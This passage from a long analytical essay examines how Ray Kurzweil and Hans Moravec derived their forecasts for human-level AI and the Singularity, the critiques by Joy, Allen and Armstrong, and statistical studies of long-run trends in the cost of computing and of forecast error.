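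Kurzweil's model doesn't match his fitted curve, on which the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. If the model were right, spending on computing would also have risen only 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year. But in Kurzweil's book, annual spending rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion in the 25 years to 2030. With that tenfold rise, the model's doubling time falls from 14 months in 2005 to about six weeks in 2030, compared with ten months on the fitted curve. A model in which extra money buys much less extra knowledge would fit better, but it would drop Kurzweil's assumption that the two are proportional. The model offers a reason for growth to accelerate, but his dates rest on the fitted curve.

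The model also has no term for engineers. All new knowledge comes from computing, in 1910 as much as in 2000.

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, instead assumes that each fixed addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing power (V) by the same factor, so that V = exp(W). If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If computers do all the work, at a rate proportional to their speed, then dW/dt = exp(W), which gives V = 1 ÷ (1 − t) and becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil agreed that innovations multiply each other's effects and called his own proportional assumption conservative. His appendix lists equations that reach infinity at a definite time, but he set them aside because matter and energy appear to be finite and because the data matched a double exponential. He also derived the double exponential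 a second way, from a network effect in which the value of knowledge to each user grows with the logarithm of the total.

This choice affects the status of the 2045 date. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes a mathematical singularity as the point where a function breaks down, usually by shooting off towards infinity. Moravec's equation has such a point, but Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite, as he says, so his curve has no point that marks a particular year. He has to choose a level of computing and find when the curve reaches it.

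### The dates of 2001

For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. That makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's estimate and a fifth of the 10^17 that Bostrom published as his upper one. For the human race he multiplied by 10 billion people and got 2 × 10^26. The 2001 essay gives four dates:

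- $1,000 buys one brain's capacity around 2023.
- One cent buys one brain's capacity around 2037.
- $1,000 buys the whole human race's capacity around 2049.
- One cent buys the whole human race's capacity around 2059.

The fitted curve produces all four dates. But elsewhere in the same essay, Kurzweil expects supercomputers to match a human brain by 2010 and personal computers to do so by around 2020.

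To show how much the dates depend on the acceleration, the table starts from the curve's value for 2000 and holds the doubling time fixed from then on.

| Growth after 2000 | One brain for $1,000 | Human race for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's accelerating curve | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 12 months | 2023 | 2056 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| Doubling every 24 months | 2046 | 2112 |

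Kurzweil's date for computers to match one human brain holds if computing power doubles every year, but his date for matching the whole human race depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink, to about eight months by the late 2040s. If computing power instead doubled every 18 months, as it had on average for personal computers since 1981, the first date would be 11 years later and the second 35 years later.

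Errors in the brain estimate matter less, as Kurzweil pointed out. By 2005 he had halved it to 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces what each brain region does, which moves the date on his curve about a year earlier. He estimated that simulating every neuron's detailed behaviour would take 10^19, which his curve reaches in 2031.

In another adjustment to the 2001 dates, Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards count the simple sums inside a neural network (a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells) instead of ordinary calculations. He estimated that these sums need at least 100 times less computing, which is equivalent to about six years of progress. It is unclear where this adjustment enters the fitted formula, which has no hundredfold step at 2000. Its value for that year, 2,500 MIPS, is only about three times what a personal computer would have reached by doubling yearly from 1997.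 If the dates do rely on the adjustment, a $1,000 computer doing ordinary calculations would match a brain closer to 2030 than to 2023.

### The argument for 2045

The year 2045 comes from the 2005 book, where Kurzweil stopped asking what one buyer gets for $1,000 and looked at what the whole world buys in a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument with page references. Its arithmetic runs as follows:

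1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. By 2030 the world spends $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. Each year's new machines therefore add 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil allows up to 10^29 if buyers use special-purpose chips and borrow idle computers over the internet.
4. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 each also make 10^26, so a year's production equals all human brains together.
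5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26. A billion such purchases make 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil sets the date of the Singularity at 2045 because, he says, step 5 brings a profound expansion of human intelligence and step 4 does not yet do so.

The numbers in steps 1 and 5 are not on Kurzweil's own curve. The table compares them with the formula in the book's appendix. It does the same for 2020, the date *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives for computing power equal to a brain's.

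| Year | Kurzweil's stated figure for $1,000 | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10^16 | 1.1 × 10^15 |
| about 2031 | 10^17 | 6.5 × 10^18 |
| 2045 | 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^24 |

In the stated figures, price-performance rises only tenfold in the 2020s, doubling about every three years, and then a billionfold in the next 14 years, doubling every five or six months. That change is too abrupt for a smooth acceleration. On the fitted curve, the machines made in 2045 would have 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, and the billionfold surplus would arrive in 2049, which is also the year the appendix gives for 10^26 per $1,000. The appendix also gives annual spending on computing as "already about one trillion dollars", while the figure in the main text is only a little above a tenth of that.

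AI Impacts raises a different objection, that the argument compares a flow with a stock. Step 4 compares one year's production of machines with all living brains, when it should count all the machines in use. But if production doubles every year, all the machines ever made add up to at most twice the latest year's output, so the correction makes the date at most a year earlier.

How the world's computers are used matters more. Step 2 counts all spending on computing, including machines that handle payrolls and play films, and step 4 compares the total with brains as if every machine were thinking. Kurzweil argues in the other direction that machines can run at peak capacity while people use their brains poorly. Adjusting for either point would require numbers, which he does not give.

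### Why a billion?

The billionfold threshold is the weakest step in the argument, and it largely determines the date. AI Impacts could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would be profoundly disruptive if those of the early 2030s were not. It thought a billionfold surplus made some sense only as an upper bound, meaning that something disruptive should already have happened by then.

Kurzweil's curve shows how much hangs on the choice. With spending at $10^12 a year, these are the years in which annual production would reach various multiples of all human brains:

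| Annual production compared with all human brains | Year on the 2005 curve |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 |
| 1 million times | 2042 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 |

Any year in a range of 23 is available, depending on the multiple, and Kurzweil never derives the multiple from anything.

Kurzweil's descriptions of the Singularity elsewhere point to a date earlier than 2045. In the 2005 questions and answers, he predicts that machines will first match human intelligence and then redesign themselves in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow the progress. This depends on the speed of research, not just on how much more computing power machines have than human brains. A modest surplus could be enough, but even a huge one could fall short if experiments or factories set the pace. If machines reach human level in 2029 and double in power every year after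 that, as he told ACM Ubiquity (2006), a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, it is unclear why the process would take until 2045.

Kurzweil also measures progress itself, and says its rate doubles every decade. By his estimate, the progress of the whole 20th century equals about 20 years at the pace of 2000. The next 20 years' worth would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. Michael Bess's *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* objects that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's wording invites this reading, but a rate that doubles every decade does not keep halving the intervals. They come out at about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their sum grows without limit. The harder problem is that there is no agreed unit for a "year of progress", so the claim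 cannot be checked the way a price can.

### 2029 and the software

Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil later bet on the date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that he describes as much harder than the usual ones.

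In a talk reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says he used his price-performance data to arrive at 2029. The data alone gave 2020 or 2023, and he added six to nine years to allow for software, which he agreed was the more important part. In the 2001 essay, he calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient".

His plan for the software was to copy the brain's methods. In 2005 and 2006 he gave several reasons for expecting this to be finished in time:

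- The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and so was the amount of data about the brain.
- Working models followed soon after the data. Researchers had already simulated about two dozen regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of the brain's neurons.
- The design could not be too complicated, since the human genome contains it. The book puts the genome's unique information, after compression, at 30 to 100 million bytes.
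- Biologists had been through this before. Critics had once expected the human genome project to take thousands of years at the speed of early sequencing, and it finished slightly ahead of its 15-year schedule.

Kurzweil therefore expected models of every brain region by the mid-2020s and human-level machines by the end of the 2020s. He told ACM Ubiquity about a debate with a scientist who had needed 18 months to model one ion channel, a gate in a neuron's membrane. The scientist multiplied that time by the number of channels left to model and concluded that the work would take a century. Kurzweil replied that the scientist had assumed tools and computers would stay the same for a hundred years.

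That is a fair criticism of the scientist's calculation, but it does not provide a better one. Sequencing a genome means reading a known number of letters, so doubling the speed halves the time left. Nobody knew how many discoveries it would take to get from a brain scan to a working mind, and sharper scans do not bring understanding at the same rate. AI Impacts makes the related point that Kurzweil shows software progress is fast in some sense but never converts it into years that can be compared with hardware progress. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, later disputed the same step in Kurzweil's argument.

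In 2001 Kurzweil thought the most practical way to scan the brain in all its important detail would be to send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through its capillaries. He expected these robots to be viable by 2030, a year after the human-level AI they were supposed to help build. In *Reinventing humanity* (The Futurist, 2006), he moved the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology to around 2025 and left human-level AI at 2029.

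The 2001 essay describes another approach besides copying the brain: training large neural networks to understand language, after which computers could read "all of the world's literature" and gather knowledge for themselves. Kurzweil expected computers to read with understanding by the second decade of the century. Today's language models were developed in a way much closer to this than to brain scanning, but he ranked it below reverse engineering the brain, and his case for 2029 in the book depends on reverse engineering.

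None of the steps in the calculation of 2045 involves software. The result would be the same if human-level AI were predicted for 2040 instead of 2029, which is a good reason to judge the two dates separately.

### What the 2024 book kept

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both 2029 and 2045. He notes that by May 2022 the consensus forecast for human-level AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved from the 2040s and 2050s to 2029. But much of what supported the 2045 date has changed.

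The new chart covers 1939 to 2023 and leaves out the earlier electromechanical machines to keep the comparison as fair as possible. It also plots only machines that set a price-performance record. Kurzweil now describes the trend as "a roughly straight line" on the logarithmic scale, whereas in 2001 the surprise had been that the line curved. In a 2024 interview with The New York Times, which the NZ Herald republished, he said this diagonal showed why the Singularity was only 20 years away.

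The doubling time is now about 16 months, up from a year in 2001 and 2005. This matches Kurzweil's statement that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing 18 years after the 2005 book appeared. Doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000.

He also lowered his estimate for the brain to 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of his 2005 figure and the same as Moravec's from 1998. In 2005 he described the Singularity as the year in which the world would produce a billion times the capacity of all human brains, but in the 2024 book it is the time when people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their intelligence "millions-fold".

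If computing power per dollar grows at a steady exponential rate, Kurzweil's argument no longer leads to 2045. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 takes 30 doublings, or 40 years at 16 months each. If annual production of computing power matched the capacity of all human brains in the early 2030s, as the 2005 book predicted, it would reach a billion times that capacity around 2070. Even a millionfold surplus would take until the late 2050s. A tenfold increase in spending would bring these dates forward by only about four and a half years.

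## 2000 to 2015: how the dates reached the public and what critics answered

Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts reached general readers partly through Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, who was alarmed by them. Joy met Kurzweil at a technology conference in the autumn of 1998 and got part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Around the same time he found Moravec's *Robot*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (devices built molecule by molecule) might copy themselves beyond anyone's control.

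### Joy's factor of a million

Only a short passage of Joy's essay concerns chips, but it makes the danger look near. Joy wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build, in quantity, machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings, which fit into 30 years at 18 months each, the rate Joy attributed to Moore's law. At Moore's own two years per doubling, the gain would be about 33,000-fold. Joy adopted Kurzweil's conclusion but not his accelerating growth curve, which would give a gain of about a billionfold.

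The millionfold gain Joy predicted would meet Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power but not Kurzweil's, although Joy judged it "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". A personal computer of 2000 ran at roughly 1,000 MIPS, so a machine a million times as fast would perform about 10^15 operations per second, which is ten times Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of the 2 × 10^16 that Kurzweil used. At Joy's rate, reaching Kurzweil's figure would take another six or seven years.

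The forecast also relied on a technology that was still in the laboratory. Until 1999 Joy had expected physical limits to slow chips from about 2010. Ten years of 18-month doublings multiply speed by only about 100, so he expected the remaining factor of 10,000 to come from molecular electronics, in which single molecules act as circuit elements. He had changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that the technology was now practical. About ten years earlier, other physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work. Joy expected molecular electronics to mature quickly and become very profitable by 2010. Chipmakers stayed with silicon, so Joy's reason for his date proved wrong, although chips kept improving after 2010.

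Joy wrote that advances in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. That date left no time for writing the software, for which Moravec had allowed about a decade and Kurzweil six to nine years. Yet Joy knew better than most people that fast hardware is not intelligence. He had helped to design three families of microprocessor, and he wrote that after 20 years of trying he still could not make computers as reliable as he wanted.

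### What the retellings dropped

The technology press picked up the essay within weeks. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, published in March 2000, mentioned the 30 further years of Moore's law and the switch to molecular electronics but left out the millionfold increase in computing power and the year 2030. It also described Joy as "optimistic" about Moore's law, although he feared what its continuation would bring. The writer doubted that the robots Joy described would arrive in our lifetimes, if ever, and speculated that no machine could be more intelligent than its inventor. Deep Blue had already beaten all of its programmers at chess, so such a limit could not apply to every skill.

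Business magazines focused on Kurzweil himself. O'Keefe's profile for Fortune, *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (2007), reported that Kurzweil charged $25,000 a speech and had given 40 in the previous year. O'Keefe wrote that computers would surpass human intelligence "by 2027" and that the Singularity would arrive by 2045. Kurzweil's published date for human-level machines was 2029. The earlier year may come from rounding, since O'Keefe also wrote that computers would become conscious "in about 20 years". The profile mentions neither the $1,000 price nor any number of calculations per second, so readers could not use it to check whether the forecast was on course.

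Fortune's version of the genome example also lacked a clear unit. Kurzweil told audiences that researchers had sequenced only 1% of the human genome after seven years, and that seven yearly doublings from there reach 100%. O'Keefe adds that Kurzweil thinks humanity is near "that 1% moment" in technology as a whole. Unlike the genome, technology has no known total from which to calculate 1%.

The profile also misstated the terms of Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor. According to O'Keefe, Kapor bet that no computer would demonstrate human-level consciousness by 2029. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, describes a $20,000 wager about whether a computer will pass the Turing test by that year. Judges can decide whether a machine passed for a person in conversation, but they have no agreed way to tell whether it is conscious.

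By 2011 the ideas had a large audience. *Machines of Loving Grace* names Time, Wired and Rolling Stone among the magazines that covered Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, and in 2008 he had co-founded Singularity University, a training organisation, with money from Google and other companies. The word "Singularity" had become vague. In October 2011, Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* defined it as the time "when artificial intelligence becomes greater than human intelligence". This is close to Vinge's meaning, but Kurzweil expected it around 2029, some 16 years before what he called the Singularity. The same month, The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* called the Singularity "the melding of mind with machine" and said that Kurzweil had thought it "just around the corner" more than a decade before. But in the 2001 essay it quoted, he had put a $1,000 computer with the power of a human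 brain about 20 years away, and the computing power of all humanity nearly 50 years away.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil answered the writer Kevin Kelly, who had criticised his use of exponential growth. He explained that "Singularity" refers to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see, rather than to a point of infinity. This definition makes the Singularity a limit on what people can foresee, but it gives no reason to choose 2045, a year he had tied to computing power a billion times that of human brains.

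### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

Some critics attacked Kurzweil's outlook more than his arithmetic. Kapor told Fortune that a religious impulse drove the whole idea. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human stupidity and greed might wreck civilisation before any singularity. Kurzweil usually answered such worries by saying that the price-performance of computing had improved steadily through two world wars and the Great Depression. That is good evidence that the trend can survive disasters of that size, but not that it could survive one that left nobody to build computers.

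Paul Allen's objection bore directly on the dates. In October 2011, shortly before the Singularity Summit (Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* counts hundreds of enthusiasts there), Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT's Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs the argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software:

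- understand the brain in scientific detail;
- duplicate a brain without necessarily understanding it;
- build something equivalent from scratch.

Allen and Greaves concluded that none of these would deliver human-level AI by 2045. They thought that understanding the brain in time would require science to accelerate massively, and they expected it to slow down instead. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they call the obstacle the "complexity brake". They argued that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and that conceptual breakthroughs do not arrive on schedule. Their main example was the brain, where closer study kept revealing more variation among neurons.

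McCarthy had made a similar objection to Moravec in 1976, arguing that the field lacked ideas, not processing power. Allen and Greaves added a reason to expect the ideas to come slowly. If they were right, a forecaster could not find the AI date by adding six or nine years to the hardware date, because there was no trend from which to estimate the gap between them.

A week later, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil Responds* that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book whose title he had parodied, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil said he had written the book to answer such criticisms, including the claims that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated.

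The book does answer the complexity brake. Kurzweil argues from the genome that fairly compact rules must generate the brain's wiring, so scientists do not have to explain every neuron separately. This limits how much there is to discover, but not how long discovery takes, since a short set of rules can be very hard to find. Allen and Greaves gave no rate for the brake, so it is a reason to distrust the 2045 date but cannot be used to calculate a later one.

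Kurzweil had also changed his schedule for neuroscience. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years and called this conservative. His main evidence, published like the exchange on the website Edge, was Lloyd Watts's working models of more than a dozen regions that process sound. This schedule allowed the full set of models to arrive as late as 2031, two years after the human-level machines they were supposed to make possible. By 2005 he had brought the models forward to the mid-2020s. In 2010 he pointed to the Blue Brain Project, which expected to simulate a neocortex on the human scale by 2018, and to a digital atlas of the mouse brain from the institute Allen had founded. The simulation was not achieved by 2018, and Allen was closer to the truth on the pace of brain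 science.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, discussed duplicating a brain and argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. But somebody still has to decide which details the scan must capture, and copying a brain without understanding it takes more computing, about a thousand times more by Kurzweil's own estimates.

AI developers later trained large networks on text. Their success counts against Allen and Greaves's premise that capable software would have to wait for a deep scientific understanding of cognition. The developers also did without the brain models on which Kurzweil had based his case for 2029. Their success still gives him some support, because training such networks takes enormous amounts of computing, and nobody could have tried it without cheap hardware.

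### Scoring the predictions for 2009

Nobody in 2011 could check a forecast for 2045, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made predictions for 2009, which Kurzweil had scored himself in October 2010. Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and he combined the first two groups to get 86%. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier tally of 108 predictions, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94%. The number of predictions depends on how the scorer divides up the text.

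Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years. He argued that he had made his forecasts by decade, while his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. His example was a film he was making, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision of the future would still be essentially right.

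The chapter on computers has 26 predictions, of which he marked 19 correct, 3 essentially correct and 4 partly correct. Counting the first two groups as correct gives 85%, almost the same as his overall score. Most of the 26 predictions concern products, such as portable computers and wireless links, and only three state an amount of computing power.

| Prediction for 2009 | Evidence Kurzweil gave | His mark |
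|---|---|---|
| A $1,000 computer performs about 10^12 calculations per second | A $500 graphics card with a peak of 0.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, in a $1,000 machine | Correct |
| Supercomputers match the brain, at 2 × 10^16 | A machine running at just over 10^15; another of 2 × 10^16 due to start work in 2012 | Essentially correct |
| Idle computers on the internet together match the brain | Folding@home, a volunteer network, at 3.9 × 10^15 | Correct |

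The $1,000 prediction was correct only for peak performance and only with a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations in parallel. The supercomputer was about twenty times too slow. One critic called that prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil called it a few years early. Both descriptions fit, because a large gap in speed closes quickly when speed grows exponentially. The prediction about the volunteer network is harder to defend. Kurzweil noted that the network had almost a quarter of the brain's capacity (a fifth, on the figure in the row above) and still marked the prediction correct.

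Outside assessors were much harsher. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes found most of the predictions wrong. One prediction was that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion, but Kurzweil's own scorecard refers to "the recent economic downturn". His price-performance trend did continue through the recession.

Kurzweil complained, with some justice, that critics picked out his failures. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong avoided that problem by having volunteers assess the predictions in random order. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the book's forecasts into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum Less Wrong and a futurology group on Reddit. Eighteen people signed up, and nine made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, Armstrong told assessors to allow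 predictions until 2011 to come true, to ignore how obvious they were, and to give Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt when the wording was ambiguous. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia chose which statements to assess.

| Assessor and target year | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
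| Armstrong's nine volunteers, 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group, 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap comes from how words such as "common" are interpreted. Kurzweil marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, citing analysts who expected chips with vertical connections to make up 6% of the market by 2015. He also marked as correct his prediction about computers that reliably recognise their owners' faces, while admitting that such systems were not yet in wide use. Armstrong's instructions did not allow such generous marking.

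Armstrong still thought Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% is far better than chance for predictions this specific, but one with "very poor self-assessment". He had no control group to show what an informed person would have scored in 1999. One commenter added that many of the predictions tend to be right or wrong together, so one correct guess about chip speeds could count several times.

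The last row of the table comes from a 2020 repeat of the assessment, which covered the book's predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the assessors marked 52% of the statements as plainly false. Many of these were about virtual reality. For example, Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images that could fool a person into thinking the caller was in the room.

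Armstrong's percentages do not separate hardware from the rest. A reader who had graded the earlier predictions commented on the 2013 results that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while his software forecasts were generally much better. After skimming the predictions for 2019, the same reader thought this was even more true of them. Speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough only in the last few years before 2020. This is one person's impression, without a published count, but Allen's objection would lead one to expect the opposite.

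## 2001 to 2017: measuring the long-run trend and the errors of extrapolation

Moravec and Kurzweil drew accelerating curves through machines they had picked themselves, then extended the curves to predict dates. Between 2001 and 2017, several researchers studied the same trend with more data and formal statistics. They measured how fast the cost of computing had fallen, tested whether the fall was speeding up, and estimated the typical error of such forecasts.

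### The cost of a calculation since 1850

The Yale economist William Nordhaus produced the longest series. He published a first version, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), in the same year as Kurzweil's essay on accelerating returns. The finished study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the desktop computer.

Nordhaus rated each device by how many standard computations it could do per second, and set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one. Such a person adds two five-digit numbers in about 7 seconds and multiplies them in about 80. No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so he linked several tests. Up to about 1944 he used the time a machine took to add. For the next three decades he relied mainly on a formula that combines calculating speed, memory, word length and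 the time needed to get data in and out. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that perform tasks such as compressing files and playing chess.

To convert speed into a cost of computing, he counted 10% of each machine's price per year as interest and another 10% as depreciation, divided the total by 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs. A $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before running costs.

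By 2006 computers were about 2 trillion times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 7 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. The abstract gives the range as 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion. Hardly any of this improvement came before the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Nordhaus estimated that the trend most likely broke in 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well.

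| Period | Yearly fall in cost (logarithmic) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 11 months |
| After 1995 | 61% | 14 months |

These are logarithmic rates, which make the arithmetic easier when growth is fast. Nordhaus's average of 45% a year since 1945 is equivalent to ordinary growth of 57% a year. The 2001 paper's 55% a year for 1940 to 2001 is probably an ordinary rate, and so not faster, because the same paper equates a gain of 1 to 5 trillion times in a century with "over 30 percent per year", which is correct only for ordinary compound growth. If so, computing power doubled every 19 months, against 18.5 months in the 2007 study. Both are close to the popular figure of 18 months, which Nordhaus,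 like many others, wrongly credits to Moore.

In Nordhaus's table, the doubling time lengthened for forty years after the war, from 18 months to more than three years, and then dropped to 11 months, whereas on Kurzweil's curve it shrinks smoothly. Only the jumps of 1945 and 1985 are statistically significant. The slowdown after 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold, and Nordhaus could not explain it.

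The oldest data are the weakest. He found 32 devices from before 1940 and considered the figures for only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine could differ threefold, which is about half of the pre-war gain on a logarithmic scale. The pre-war growth rate is therefore very uncertain, but an error of this size could not remove the break.

Linking one test to the next might also have let errors build up over the decades. As a check, a colleague ran 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. By this measure the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion in the linked series.

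The US government's price index for computers and related equipment fell about 19% a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's estimate of the cost of computing fell much faster, by about 51% a year over almost the same period. He attributes the difference to official statisticians pricing components rather than performance, and to computers containing much besides their processors. In late 2005 an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel chip, and the drives, ports and software that made up the rest were not getting cheaper as quickly. Forecasters need Nordhaus's measure to estimate when a given amount of computing will become affordable, but economists pricing whole computers do not need it.

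### A bend or a break

A flat line followed by a steep one can look like a smooth curve, especially when there are few early points. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) compared how well the two shapes fit six data series: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the same three per dollar. Five of the series reach back to the nineteenth century. They include only machines that beat all earlier ones.

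Their model adds one number, λ, to ordinary exponential growth:

**y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)**

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and α and β set the starting level and the pace. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes a plain exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, when performance becomes infinite.

In all six series λ was statistically significantly below zero, so the group rejected plain exponential growth in favour of superexponential growth. The formula also gives a year in which each curve becomes infinite, but the uncertainties were far too large for those years to be meaningful. Infinite performance is impossible, so such growth must break down before then.

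Nagy and colleagues then compared four curves: a plain exponential, their own curve, two exponentials joined at a break, and Kurzweil's double exponential. They used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials scored best in five of the six series. Kurzweil's curve scored worse than Nagy and colleagues' own curve in four of the six and came third overall. The differences were too small to establish which curve was best, and Nagy and colleagues could rule out only the plain exponential.

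This evidence supports Kurzweil's claim that information technology improved faster than exponentially over a century or more, and it is much better than his 49 machines. It does not support his particular curve, so it does little for his later dates. If Nordhaus's picture is right, most of the acceleration happened once, when electronics replaced gears and levers, and there is no reason to expect the ever shorter doubling times on which Kurzweil's 2049 date for matching the whole human race depends.

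Nagy and colleagues point out that if a trend made of joined exponentials can break once, it can break again. Nordhaus's table already has a second break, in 1985. All four curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards, so a good fit to the past is a poor guide to which curve to extend.

Part of the dispute about Kurzweil was also over the meaning of "exponential". According to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Tuomi used the word strictly and Kurzweil used it very loosely. When Tuomi denied that growth had been exponential, Kurzweil took him to mean that it had been linear. MIRI's author often met readers of books like Kurzweil's who believed that all information technologies show roughly exponential trends all the time, which is true only if "roughly" is taken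 in a very broad sense.

### How far extrapolations miss

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested a forecasting method on past data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. They also derived a formula for how large the errors should be.

Forecasters usually draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat departures from it as temporary. After a bad year, cost should return to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

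**y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)**

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of cost. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in *y*, and is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock, *n*, varies randomly from year to year, and its standard deviation, *K*, is the volatility. In this model, cost does not tend to return to a fixed trend line. If progress stalls for a year, the forecaster starts from the higher cost and does not expect faster progress later to make up for the stall.

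To forecast τ years ahead, one takes the latest cost and adds τ times the average yearly change over the past *m* years. Two things can go wrong:

- New shocks arrive every year and add up. After τ years their variance (the square of the typical error) is K² × τ.
- The forecaster has estimated the drift from only *m* yearly changes, so it is slightly off. The variance of this estimate is K²/m. The mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it contributes K² × τ²/m.

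The forecaster must also estimate *K* from the same *m* changes, which adds a correction that matters when *m* is small. Altogether:

**expected value of (error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)**

For short forecasts, most of the error comes from random variation and grows with the square root of time. Once a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated slope becomes the larger source, and the total error grows almost in proportion to time.

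Dividing by *K* puts beer and transistors on the same scale, so the two researchers could pool all their forecasts. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This kind of test, called a hindcast, produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with what had happened.

Forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, so one bad year often follows another. With a single correlation parameter of 0.63 for all technologies, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon. Beyond about 11 years, progress seemed slightly slower than forecast, although few series are long enough to show this. Longer histories gave better forecasts, and technologies that improved faster were also more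 volatile.

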